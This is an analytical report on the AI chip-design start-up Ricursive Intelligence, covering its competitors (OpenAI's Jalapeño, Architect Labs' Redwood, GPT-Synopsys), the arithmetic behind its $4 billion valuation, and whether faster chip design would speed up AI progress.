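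Ricursive could instead train on small blocks or use quick estimates of quality, but AlphaChip's proxy cost predicted timing poorly. A language model trained on a similar shortcut could learn to produce designs that score well but fail after routing. Checking whether RTL code works correctly is easier because simulating a small block is fast and gives a clear answer, so Ricursive's approach seems more likely to work there first.

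## How much of chip design can AI already do, and who else offers it?

AI can already improve the RTL code of commercial chips, and some of those improvements are in finished chips. It has also helped one person take a small design to tape-out. No company has yet published a large, competitive chip that an AI system designed from a specification without a team of engineers, which is what Ricursive wants to sell.

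OpenAI has the strongest published results. It is also working with Synopsys on a model that would do much of what Ricursive's platform is supposed to do.

### The best result for each step

| Step | Strongest published result | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | People decided what to build, and AI explored design options for OpenAI's Jalapeño | Working silicon, but AI's share is unknown |
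| Improving existing RTL | OpenAI's models shrank Jalapeño's arithmetic units by 10–13% | Working silicon (the percentages are estimates) |
| Writing new RTL | Architect Labs' Redwood, an AI accelerator | Running on a programmable chip |
| Verification | Redwood's tests and proofs | Running on a programmable chip |
| Macro placement | AlphaChip's layouts in Google's TPUs | Chips in use, but the advantage is disputed |
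| Remaining layout and signoff | AMD halved its time to signoff with Synopsys's AI tools | Company figure |
| Whole design to tape-out | One person with AI agents, in five weeks | Small design sent to a factory |

Models seem to be better at designing a small processor from scratch than at improving an existing one. OpenAI tested this in November 2026 with two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) describes the test in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*. In some of the 9,881 scored attempts, the model had to speed up a core's existing RTL code, and in others it had to design the core from a written specification. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or was more than 16 times as large as the original. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle and on its estimated clock speed.

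Every generation of models generally did better when working from a specification. But this task was easier because the specification could leave out features that the original core had to support, such as performance counters. The area limit is also very generous, and the clock speeds were estimated before routing.

To verify a redesigned block, engineers need to know that it gives the same outputs as the old version for every legal sequence of inputs, even though the two store different things internally. Suppose a model saves area by removing a register that held a result while the next block was busy. The new circuit's arithmetic is still correct, and it passes every test in which the next block never pauses, but it loses a result the first time that block does pause.

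There is less public evidence for the later steps. Synopsys (2026) reported in January that AMD had halved its time to signoff and roughly doubled its productivity with Synopsys's AI tools. It also reported that AMD's overall design costs fell by a factor of five, which is hard to reconcile with the productivity figure. If labour is 50–70% of the cost, as Sequoia Capital says, doubling productivity would save only 25–35%. The fivefold figure probably covers a narrower set of tasks.

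Verkor, the start-up behind *Design Conductor*, has published two more ambitious projects. According to the titles of two papers cited in *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for such research, Verkor's agent designed a 1.5 GHz processor that can run Linux, and a later version designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. Both appear to be finished designs rather than manufactured chips.

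*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a design that did go to a factory. One person, working evenings and weekends with a group of AI agents, went from an empty code repository to tape-out in five weeks. The project also verified each layer, from the application down to the circuit, though not all to the same standard. Expert teams took years to build earlier verified systems. But this design was small and shared its manufacturing run with other people's projects, which keeps the cost low, and it is still far from a commercial AI chip.

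### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is built for inference (running trained models). OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking technology.

OpenAI reports nine months from initial design to tape-out. It wrote "design to production" in one line of its announcement, but the chip existed only as engineering samples at that point. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. That puts the tape-out in autumn 2025 and the start of the nine months in early 2025, so the two figures are compatible. OpenAI also began using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025, according to Leiphone.

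The models explored different ways to build parts of the chip, shortened design and verification cycles, and improved the arithmetic circuits, according to OpenAI (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). The arithmetic work is the best documented of these.

Leiphone gives the example of dot products, which AI chips constantly compute by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. With 16 pairs, the circuit needs 15 additions. If it adds the products one after another, the signal passes through 15 adders in a row. If it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, the signal passes through only four.

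The designer must also decide where to put the registers that hold intermediate results between clock ticks. If the original numbers have 8 bits each, storing all 16 products takes 256 bits. Storing the eight sums after the first round of additions takes 136 bits, and the four sums after the second round take 72. Moving the registers later saves area, but more logic has to finish before the tick. Synthesis software mostly keeps the registers where the RTL puts them, but a model that rewrites the RTL can move them.

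With changes like these, OpenAI's models made one of Jalapeño's multipliers about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two ticks to one. An adder shrank by about the same percentage but still takes two ticks. OpenAI estimates that the changes reduced the area of standard cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, two of the chip's main arithmetic parts. The percentage saving for the whole chip must be smaller, because much of it is memory and wiring that these figures don't cover.

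The project still relied heavily on standard EDA tools. The area figures come from synthesis software, and Broadcom was responsible for the silicon implementation, which normally includes the layout. OpenAI hasn't said which tools the two companies used, but there is no sign that a model replaced any of them.

It is unclear how much time AI saved. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time for a chip like this at 18 to 24 months, but notes that Broadcom can work faster than other companies because it reuses its circuits in different customers' chips. In June, OpenAI said its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". In August, it said AI had enabled the nine-month schedule, but it has not published a breakdown of the time saved. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so experienced engineers and Broadcom's existing circuits probably explain most of the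 speed.

The chip works well. SemiAnalysis tested Jalapeño at OpenAI's laboratories with its public benchmark. On the open model DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño processed about 1.7 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB300, based on rated power of 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 watts for the GB300. Each GB300 was still about 20% faster, at roughly 16,500 tokens a second compared with 13,700. These results reflect the whole architecture, so they don't measure what AI contributed to the design.

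AI has since helped OpenAI program the chip. Engineers using OpenAI's coding agent took two months to get three models that weren't in the original plan running fast. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Using AI for this work could save a lot of money, since software is the largest item in IBS's estimate of a new chip's cost.

OpenAI has also used its models on AMD's chips. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the models improved power, performance and area (PPA) by as much as 14% on circuits from AMD's flagship GPU. This doesn't mean that the whole GPU will be 14% faster, as the headline might suggest, and OpenAI hasn't said how the gain divides between the three measures. The result is still impressive, because AMD's engineers had already spent years optimising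 those circuits.

In this project, the models rewrote the RTL, and Synopsys tools checked that each change preserved the block's behaviour and measured its effect. OpenAI says the project made about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to the factory, but nobody has published measurements from the finished chips yet.

### Architect Labs' Redwood

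Redwood, a chip design from the Palo Alto start-up Architect Labs, covers more of the design process than OpenAI's published work but is further from a finished chip. It is meant for robots, drones and other devices that run AI models on little power. Two human architects drafted the specification, and the company's AI system generated the design in less than two weeks, according to a press release quoted by R&D World. Architect Labs says the system also wrote the tests, formal proofs, firmware and low-level code for running AI models, with no human intervention beyond the specification.

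Redwood runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can reconfigure to act as a different circuit. This is good evidence that the RTL works, because an FPGA can run real programs much faster than a simulator.

But an FPGA's transistors and wires are already in place. Although software still has to fit the design onto them, nobody had to place Redwood's macros on an empty chip, build its power grid, satisfy a factory's rules or risk the price of a set of masks.

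Architect Labs says its tests reached 95% coverage on every block, meaning they triggered 95% of the situations on the test plan. That is a strong result for two weeks, but the last few per cent usually take the longest. Engineers would probably want higher coverage before paying for an expensive chip's masks.

Redwood's advantage over Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, is a projection. Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform as a custom chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre technology, then compared the estimate with measurements of a Jetson.

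A test on the FPGA measures how many clock ticks a task takes, and the count should be the same on a custom chip if its memory is fast enough. The test can't measure how fast the custom chip's clock will run after routing or how much power the chip will use. Suppose a task takes 50 million ticks, or 0.2 seconds on the FPGA at 250 MHz. A custom chip would take 0.05 seconds at a projected 1 GHz, but if one slow path limited its clock to 700 MHz, it would take 0.071 seconds, or 43% longer.

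In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection", which seems fair. Nvidia plans to release the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current Super version, so a manufactured Redwood would probably have to compete with the new model.

### The agreement between OpenAI and Synopsys

On 30 September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced that they would develop GPT-Synopsys, a model for designing chips (Synopsys, 2026). Most AI agents for chip design connect a general-purpose model to electronic design automation (EDA) tools. The two companies want to train GPT-Synopsys to use these tools as an expert would, by running them, interpreting their reports, changing the design and trying again. An engineer would set a goal, such as meeting the timing requirements, and review the result.

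OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop the model, and the two companies will sell it together and share the revenue, according to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*. Customers will get the model, computing power and tool licences as one package, and the model will run on OpenAI's infrastructure. The companies promise not to train it on customers' data.

The licence is especially valuable to OpenAI because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and Synopsys's tools provide measurements that chip engineers already trust. The licence lets OpenAI train a model on the same reports that its future customers will use to judge the model's work.

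The announcement contains no price, release date or test results, and mentions only "early technology engagements" with unnamed chip companies. The best evidence that GPT-Synopsys could work is the AMD project, which used OpenAI's models with Synopsys's tools.

The goal of GPT-Synopsys is also more modest than Ricursive's. It would help a customer's engineers, while Ricursive wants to serve companies that have no chip engineers. But chip companies with design teams are the most obvious early customers for both, and they may need only what GPT-Synopsys offers.

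### The other competitors

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell the tools that most of the new AI systems depend on. Synopsys started with logic synthesis and Cadence became the leading supplier of layout tools, according to SemiAnalysis. Siemens entered the market in 2017 by buying Mentor Graphics, which is particularly strong in verification and physical design. Synopsys also licenses ready-made circuit blocks.

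At a chip-design conference in July, Synopsys (2026) presented new agents, developed with Nvidia, that are supposed to work on long design tasks without supervision. Nvidia, an investor in Ricursive, is therefore also a partner of one of Ricursive's largest competitors.

Among the start-ups, ChipAgents sells agents for verification, and Verkor sells an agent that covers more of the design process. Cognichip and Agentrys are also developing AI for chip designers.

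Architect Labs has the plan most similar to Ricursive's. It wants to let any company have its own chip, and it uses the same word, "designless". It has raised much less money, with a $24 million seed round led by Kindred Ventures, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. One of its investors is Jeff Dean, who co-wrote the AlphaChip paper with Ricursive's founders.

Ebrahim Hussain, who worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, founded Architect Labs with Aaditya Subedi, an AI researcher. Hussain argues in Manufacturing Business Technology's *New Firm Emerges from Stealth* that AI needs a completely new design process, and that companies should not force agents into workflows that were "never built for them". OpenAI and Synopsys are taking the opposite approach. Architect Labs still used commercial EDA software to help verify Redwood.

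### Design data and slow feedback

All these companies need real chip designs to train their models, and most of those designs belong to chip companies that keep them secret. A model could learn from finished RTL, but the failed versions, the tool reports on those failures, the engineers' fixes, and measurements of the manufactured chip may be more useful. Public designs rarely come with these records, and few are as large as a commercial AI chip.

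The other obstacle is slow feedback, since it can take days of tool time to find out whether a change was good. Companies can reduce this problem by running the fastest checks first. For example, if a model proposes 1,000 changes to a block, one-minute simulations might rule out 900 of them, and an hour of synthesis for each of the remaining 100 might rule out another 90. Each of the last ten would then get a full day of layout and timing analysis. This would take about 357 hours of tool time, compared with 24,000 hours for putting all 1,000 through layout and timing analysis. However, the quick checks may reject the change that would have been best after routing.

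| | Access to real designs | Access to reliable feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tool seller (Synopsys) | Its own licensed blocks, but customers' designs only with permission | Its own tools, without paying for licences |
| Model company (OpenAI) | Its own chips, and AMD's circuits through a partnership | Synopsys's tools, under licence |
| Chip designer (Nvidia, AMD) | All its past projects, including the failures | Licensed tools and measurements of finished chips |
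| Ricursive | No announced source | No announced agreement with a tool seller |

Companies that design chips have the best data for training AI to do it. Nvidia was already training language models on its internal design data in 2023, as Merritt described in *Silicon Volley* on the company's blog. But each company's data covers only how that company designs chips, and its rivals are unlikely to share theirs.

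A tool seller such as Synopsys has the opposite problem. It can run its software as often as its computers allow and knows exactly how that software works, but its customers own the most valuable designs. The promise not to train GPT-Synopsys on their data should reassure them, but it also prevents the model from learning from their projects.

OpenAI has dealt with both problems better than a model company could on its own. It designs chips itself, and a second generation of Jalapeño is well into development, so it will own a growing record of what worked. It has also worked on AMD's circuits and licensed Synopsys's tools. Google could do something similar internally, since it has its own models and many generations of TPUs.

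This leaves Ricursive at a disadvantage. Nvidia owns shares in the company, but that doesn't give Ricursive access to Nvidia's designs. Ricursive can start with small open designs and generate its own practice tasks. For larger designs, it probably needs a customer that will share past projects, or a chip of its own. It also needs licences for design tools, and the companies that sell them are now its competitors.

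Confidentiality may be Ricursive's best selling point. GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI's infrastructure, and a company that competes with OpenAI may not want to send its chip designs there. A model the size of Ripple can run on a customer's own machines, so the customer wouldn't have to send its designs elsewhere. Ricursive hasn't said whether it will offer its platform this way. Goldie has said Ricursive might start building its own chips, and it could lose some customers' trust if it does.

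## Is $4 billion a reasonable price?

A price of $4 billion was normal for a prominent AI start-up in 2026, but little that Ricursive had shown by January justified it. The price makes sense mainly for investors who think the company has a real chance of replacing much of the human labour in chip design. If Ricursive only sold better design software, it would need nearly a third of that market to give investors the return they usually want.

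### The investors' case

Lightspeed's argument starts with the founders. Chahal and colleagues cite AlphaChip's use at Google and MediaTek as proof that AI chip design has already worked "at production scale", and praise the founders' ability to hire from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Apple and Cadence.

Google's use of AlphaChip is a real track record, but it covers only one step of chip design. It doesn't show that AI can write and verify a whole chip, which is what the investors are paying for.

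The second argument is that a company that can do chip engineers' work could charge much more than one that sells them better software. Sequoia Capital puts the average cost of designing a chip at $200–250 million for 7-nanometre technology and $600–650 million for 3-nanometre. It attributes 50–70% of this to labour and only 5–15% to EDA tools, which works out to $300–455 million for labour and $30–98 million for tools on a 3-nanometre chip.

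Sequoia also argues that speed can be worth more than the savings. It cites reports from 2024 that a delay of several months to Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips, could cost more than $10 billion in revenue. That is about 15 times the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip. But very few chips earn enough for a delay to be that expensive.

The third argument is that cheaper design would create new customers. Lightspeed points out that only companies with large teams and expensive software licences can have custom chips today. Suppose a custom chip would save a company $500 compared with a standard one, and masks cost $30 million. The company needs 460,000 chips to break even if design costs $200 million, but only 100,000 if design costs $20 million.

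This could be a large market, but nobody knows how many companies need 100,000 chips of their own and don't already have a design team. Sequoia cites Nvidia, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Tesla to show the demand for AI chips, but all five can afford engineers.

Felicis defends the lack of a product as a deliberate choice. Detweiler and Delcambre argue that scientists do better work when investors don't push them to sell something early. That may be true of research, but without a product, investors had no sales figures to check the price against.

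### The sceptics' case

In January, Ricursive had announced no product, customers or revenue. It had fewer than ten employees, so its valuation came to more than $400 million per employee. It also hadn't published any technical result that would explain the jump in its valuation since the seed round.

The founders' best-known result is disputed too. AlphaChip did worse than a commercial tool on public designs, and Google's evidence that it does better on TPUs is mostly secret. Lightspeed calls the TPU layouts "superhuman" and doesn't mention the dispute.

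In *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, Peddie notes that critics think self-improving AI has so far worked only for narrow tasks, but he concludes that Ricursive must have something because otherwise it wouldn't have received $335 million. This reasoning is circular if the question is whether investors paid too much. They may have seen private results, but they may also have been betting on the founders.

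Ricursive also has to compete with the established companies Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which together earn more than 90% of EDA revenue, according to Huxiu. Customers have built up years of scripts and circuit libraries around these companies' tools, which are closely matched to each factory's manufacturing process. A customer that switches has to retest everything, and a mistake could mean a failed tape-out.

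Even a good product would take time to sell. According to Huxiu, fewer than ten people typically take part in a trial of an AI design agent, using four or five licences for 12 to 18 months at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars. The chip company decides whether to buy more only after the trial. Huxiu expects companies like Ricursive, which want to deliver whole designs or chips, to take longer to earn money than companies that sell agents to existing design teams. Chip companies may see companies like Ricursive as competitors and refuse to share data.

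### What would a tenfold return take?

Venture investors often want an early investment to have a chance of returning at least ten times their money, because many of their other investments will fail. Ricursive's value would have to grow more than tenfold to give Series A investors that return, because each later sale of shares will shrink their percentage of the company.

The value the company needs is

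V = m × P / r

Suppose Ricursive holds three more rounds and sells 10% of the company in each. The Series A investors would keep 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, of their original percentage, so their 7.5% would shrink to about 5.5%. To return ten times their investment, Ricursive would have to grow from its $4 billion post-money valuation to 10 × $4 billion / 0.729, or about $55 billion.

Training AI models is expensive, so the dilution could be higher. With four rounds of 15% each, r is 0.52 and the company would have to be worth about $77 billion. For comparison, Sequoia put the market value of Synopsys and Cadence at $90 billion to $100 billion each when it invested in Ricursive.

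### Tools, labour or whole chips?

Whether $55 billion is realistic depends on what Ricursive replaces. The world spent about $12.5 billion on EDA tools in 2025, according to Huxiu's sum of the industry's quarterly figures. Licensed circuit blocks and services bring the total to $21.2 billion. In their 2025 financial years, Synopsys's revenue was $7.05 billion and Cadence's was $5.30 billion, but both figures include more than tools.

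AI hasn't reduced this spending so far. Total revenue grew 10.3% in the last quarter of 2025 (SEMI, *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue*, 2026) and 12.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year*, 2026). AI agents may even increase demand for tools, because they try more designs than people do and have to test each one.

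Huxiu puts the cost of design labour at more than $80 billion a year. It gives no source, but the number is plausible. In the middle of Sequoia's ranges, labour costs six times as much as tools, so $12.5 billion spent on tools implies $75 billion spent on labour. The ends of the ranges imply anywhere from $42 billion to $175 billion, so this is only a rough check.

The market for chips themselves is far bigger. Sales reached $403.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.6 trillion a year at that rate, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures cited in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales hit $403 billion in Q2* (2026). The research firm Omdia put the quarter's sales slightly higher, at $425 billion (Chen, 2026, *Global semiconductor revenue hits record US$425B in 2Q26*). High memory prices explain some of these sales, and memory chips are not the kind of custom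 chip Ricursive has talked about.

The table shows what a $55 billion company would need in each market. By Sequoia's figures, Synopsys and Cadence were worth 15 to 20 times their yearly revenue, so the first two rows use a ratio of 15. The ratio for chips is lower because a chip seller has to pay for manufacturing. The labour row assumes that Ricursive charges half the current cost of the engineers' work, since customers would want to save money.

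| What Ricursive replaces | Yearly spending now | Assumed ratio of value to revenue | Revenue needed | Part of the market it must replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA tools | $12.5 billion | 15 | $3.7 billion | 29% |
| Design labour | $80 billion | 15 | $3.7 billion | 9% |
| Whole chips | $1.6 trillion | 5 | $11 billion | 0.7% |

The best argument for the price is that replacing 9% of design labour looks much easier than taking 29% of the tool market from three entrenched companies, which would be extremely difficult.

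But the labour row depends heavily on the ratio of 15, which is normal for software with high profit margins. If Ricursive needs a lot of computing and many engineers to finish each customer's chip, investors may value it more like a service company. At a ratio of 5, it would need $11 billion in revenue and have to replace 27% of all design labour, which is not much easier than winning 29% of the tool market.

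Selling whole chips requires the smallest market share, but $11 billion is nearly the combined revenue of Synopsys and Cadence. Ricursive would also have to pay for masks and manufacturing, and it would compete with some of the companies it now hopes to serve.

Some evidence suggests that chip companies will pay a lot for AI that does engineers' work. ChipAgents charges the chipmaker ADI a fixed $5 million a year plus a usage fee, according to an expert interviewed for Huxiu's article. The usage fee was below $5 million, but the expert expected it to reach about $20 million, roughly what ADI spends with one of the big EDA companies. Ricursive would need about 150 customers paying $25 million a year to reach $3.7 billion. ChipAgents says more than 120 semiconductor companies use its product, although most of them probably pay far less than ADI.

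### What chance of success does the price need?

Suppose Ricursive either reaches a certain value or fails and returns nothing. If success would return N times the investors' money, they break even on average when the chance of success is 1 in N. They also give up what they could have earned elsewhere, so the table includes the chance they would need to average 15% a year over seven years, which would turn $1 into $2.66.

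| | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Later rounds | 3, each selling 10% | 4, each selling 15% |
| Value if Ricursive succeeds | $95 billion | $30 billion |
| Series A investors' return if it succeeds | 17.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 6% | 26% |
| Chance needed for 15% a year | 15% | 68% |

In the optimistic case, the price requires a 15% chance that Ricursive grows to about the size of Cadence or Synopsys. That chance seems high for a company that had no product, even with excellent founders. In the pessimistic case, the price is clearly too high, because it requires a 68% chance of being worth $30 billion, and no start-up at this stage has that.

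An investor who thinks Ricursive could be worth $200 billion by replacing a large part of design labour needs only a 7% chance of that outcome to expect the same 15% annual return, assuming the optimistic case's dilution. Much of the disagreement about the price is therefore about how big the company could get.

The calculation is a little too harsh because failed start-ups are not always worthless. A large company might buy Ricursive for its researchers, and the Series A investors may be entitled to get their $300 million back first. If half of the failures ended with investors getting their money back this way, the chance of success needed to break even in the pessimistic case would fall from 26% to 15%.

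### Why the company is probably worth less than $4 billion

That right to be repaid first is also why the $4 billion figure probably overstates the company's value, since the figure prices the older shares as if they had the same right. Suppose there is an equal chance that someone buys Ricursive for $200 million or for $5.33 billion. In a $200 million sale, the Series A investors take all of it, assuming they are paid before everyone else. In a $5.33 billion sale, they are better off taking their 7.5%, or $400 million, instead of repayment. On average they receive $300 million, which is what they paid, even though the company is worth about $2.77 billion on average, less than $4 billion.

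The investors have therefore paid a fair price, even though the company is worth only $2.77 billion and its announced valuation is $4 billion. The difference arises because the older shares are worth less than the new ones. If the new shares cost $37 each, as in the earlier example with 100 million existing shares, each older share is worth less than $25. This matters most to employees, who may judge a job offer by the price that investors paid.

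Finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion and used the terms in legal filings to estimate what each type of share was worth. On average, the reported valuation was 48% higher than their estimate of the company's fair value. Some of the largest gaps came from unusually strong investor protections, such as a guaranteed return if the company went public.

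A gap of 48% would put Ricursive's value at about $2.7 billion, but its actual gap could be quite different. A start-up that many investors want to fund probably doesn't have to offer unusual protections. Even ordinary protection is valuable, though, when there is a high chance of the company being sold for a low price. If the company goes public, investors usually have to convert their preferred shares into ordinary ones, so they lose that protection in the best outcomes.

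### How does the round compare with others?

Several AI start-ups with little or no revenue raised money at similar valuations. Unconventional AI, which is developing more energy-efficient computers for AI, raised $475 million in seed funding in December 2025 at a reported valuation of $4.5 billion. The similarly named Recursive was valued at $4.65 billion in its May 2026 round, according to Wilson Sonsini. The later rounds in the table are those of Starcloud, which plans data centres in orbit (Axios, 2026), and the robotics company Genesis AI, which raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Chaturvedi, 2026).

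| Company | Announced | Raised | Valuation | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | December 2025 | $475 million | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Ricursive | January 2026 | $300 million | $4 billion | 7.5% |
| Recursive | May 2026 | over $650 million | $4.65 billion | 14% |
| Starcloud | August 2026 | $250 million | $2.3 billion | 11% |
| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | 14% |

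The last column treats every valuation as post-money, although the sources don't confirm this for Unconventional AI and Recursive. Ricursive sold the smallest stake, which suggests its founders had a strong bargaining position. It may also have needed less money than the others.

Prices for idea-stage companies stayed high during the year. Flourish, which wants to make AI use less energy, was in funding talks at a $2.5 billion valuation in April, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). In August, Axios reported that General Intuition, which trains AI on video-game content, was in talks at a valuation of $6 billion before the new money.

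These rounds show that Ricursive's price was normal for its time, but they are weak evidence that it was right. If investors were too optimistic about AI in general, they overpaid for all of these companies. The prices are also not fully independent, because Lightspeed led Ricursive's round and co-led Unconventional AI's, and Nvidia invested in Ricursive, Recursive and Starcloud.

Start-ups that look more like ordinary chip companies raised much less. Oxmiq, which licenses a graphics processor design to companies that want custom AI chips, raised a $35 million Series A (Dina, 2026, *Raja Koduri’s Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*). TYLsemi, which designs custom AI chips, launched with $43 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*). ChipAgents, which has paying customers, raised $60 million in July. Huxiu estimates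 that all the start-ups selling AI agents for chip design raised about $180 million in total in 2026, well below Ricursive's $300 million round. Investors evidently valued Ricursive as an AI laboratory working on chips.

Recursive is the closest comparison, and it has also released a model since its round. Constantin (2026) describes it in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. Like Ripple, Flint shows that its maker can build models, but a free model doesn't show how Recursive will earn enough to justify its valuation.

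Ricursive has not announced another round or a sale of existing shares since January, and Huxiu still gave its valuation as $4 billion in late October. There is no newer price to show whether investors now value the company more or less.

### Nvidia's interests

Nvidia invested in Ricursive through NVentures and also supplied the hardware on which Ricursive trained Ripple. Some of the Series A money will therefore go to Nvidia, directly or through the cloud companies that buy its chips. Arrangements like this can make demand for chips look stronger than it is, because the seller is helping to pay for its own sales. The effect here is tiny, since Ripple cost $32 million in total and Nvidia provided only part of the round.

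Nvidia could also be a customer. It designs some of the world's most valuable chips, so it would gain more than almost anyone from finishing a design a few months earlier.

But cheap custom chips would threaten Nvidia's main business. Many companies buy its GPUs because designing their own chips would take too long and cost too much, and Ricursive wants to remove both obstacles. Nvidia's investment in Ricursive would not protect it much. Even if NVentures, its venture arm, had bought the entire Series A, the stake would be worth only about $3 billion if Ricursive reached $55 billion. The investment makes more sense as a cheap way to learn about a technology that could help or hurt Nvidia.

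Nvidia's involvement is useful publicity for Ricursive, but it may put off other customers. AMD, for example, might hesitate to give its unreleased designs to a company partly owned by its biggest rival. Small shareholders don't normally see customers' files, but neither Ricursive nor Nvidia has said what information NVentures receives.

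## Would faster chip design speed up AI itself?

Faster chip design would probably speed up AI, but by much less than it shortens design time. After engineers finish a design, a factory still has to make the chips and a data centre has to install them, which together can take a year. A better design process also doesn't provide the additional chips and power behind much of the recent growth in AI computing.

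### What Ricursive claims

Ricursive Intelligence's Series A announcement calls chip design the "primary bottleneck to AI progress". This combines two separate claims, that hardware determines how fast AI advances and that slow chip design holds back the hardware. Its investors agree. According to Felicis' *Ricursive Intelligence a step change on the path to AGI*, the founders kept returning to this idea in their early discussions.

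Good evidence supports the claim about hardware. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The models have improved greatly over that period, although better training methods also contributed.

The claim about design is harder to support, and Goldie gave a more modest version of it on Sequoia Capital's podcast. When the hosts asked about the bottlenecks, she said GPUs were originally made for graphics, and chips and models designed for each other would do more useful work. That is an argument for better chips, which don't necessarily require a faster design process.

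Mirhoseini said AI methods change faster than companies can design chips, so they can't match a chip closely to the models it will run. Huxiu also writes that chip companies have to predict years ahead what AI will need, and that the methods sometimes change before the chip is finished.

Ricursive expects faster chip design to speed up AI through a feedback loop, in which better chips and better AI improve each other and lead towards superintelligence. The company is aiming for a tenfold improvement in the total cost of buying and running AI hardware, according to TBPN Digest's *Ricursive Intelligence raises $35M from Sequoia to use AI for chip design* (2025), a summary of an interview with Goldie. Ricursive hasn't published a chip that would show whether this target is realistic.

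### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The loop starts with a chip design, which a factory prints onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant cuts up the wafers and connects the chips to stacks of fast memory. A data centre operator then installs thousands of the packaged chips, along with power, cooling and network connections. An AI company trains a model on these chips, and that model can help design the next chip.

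Suppose design takes 24 months, manufacture and packaging take 5, and installation takes 7. The design time is within Sequoia Capital's range of 18 to 36 months for the most advanced chips. Estimates of the wait for the first chips after tape-out run from 8 weeks to about six months, so 5 months including packaging is reasonable. The 7 months for installation are an assumption and have to cover testing the first chips, mass-producing them and setting them up.

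If AI cuts design to one month, the speed-up is

(24 + 5 + 7) / (1 + 5 + 7) = 36 / 13 ≈ 2.8

Design becomes 24 times faster, but the whole cycle becomes only 2.8 times faster.

| Change | Length of the cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 1.0 |
| Design cut to 12 months | 24 months | 1.5 |
| Design cut to 1 month | 13 months | 2.8 |
| Design cut to nothing | 12 months | 3.0 |
| Design unchanged, the other steps halved | 30 months | 1.2 |
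| Design cut to 1 month, the other steps halved | 7 months | 5.1 |

Huxiu reports that AI is already shortening design cycles of 18 to 24 months to less than a year, so the second row of the table may soon be normal. The table leaves out the time to train the next model. If training takes two months, as it did for Reflection's Beam, cutting design to one month makes the cycle 2.5 times faster instead of 2.8.

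A year between tape-out and full use isn't a pessimistic assumption. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip probably taped out in autumn 2025, and the company still had only engineering samples when it unveiled the chip in June 2026.

As design gets faster, a mistake also lengthens the cycle by a larger percentage. If a failed tape-out adds five months, it makes a 36-month cycle 14% longer, but a 13-month cycle 38% longer. A company that designs chips in a month therefore needs verification at least as good as today's.

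Ricursive hopes the loop will accelerate as each AI designs the next chip faster. Suppose design time halves with every turn, from 24 months to 12, then 6, then 3, while the other steps still take a year. The turns would last 36, 24, 18, 15, 13.5 and 12.75 months. Six would fit into ten years, compared with three at the old speed, but no turn could take less than 12 months. To go faster than that, AI would have to speed up factories and construction too.

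### Why overlapping generations weaken the gain

Chip companies start work on their next chip before the current one reaches data centres, but the calculation so far assumes that they wait. Google's tape-outs of TPU v5e, TPU v5p and Trillium came 13 months apart. If each design took two years, Google usually had about two in progress at once.

Customers of such a company already get a new chip roughly every year. If design took one month instead of 24, the company could use fewer engineers to release chips on the same schedule rather than release them more often.

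They would get more up-to-date chips, though. In the example, a chip reaches full use 36 months after its design begins. With one-month design it would take 13 months, so its designers would have seen 23 more months of AI research and could use AI tools that are 23 months newer. This is an advantage, but the company gains it only once. After that, chips improve at the same yearly rate as before, unless the newer AI tools also make each improvement bigger.

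The company could also release chips more often. Each release would need new masks, new software and customers willing to replace hardware they had just installed. Each chip would probably also improve less on the one before it, because some of the gain between generations comes from new manufacturing technology, which doesn't arrive sooner when chips are designed faster.

### How much growth has come from better chips?

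Epoch AI collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. The number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's summary of the study, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*.

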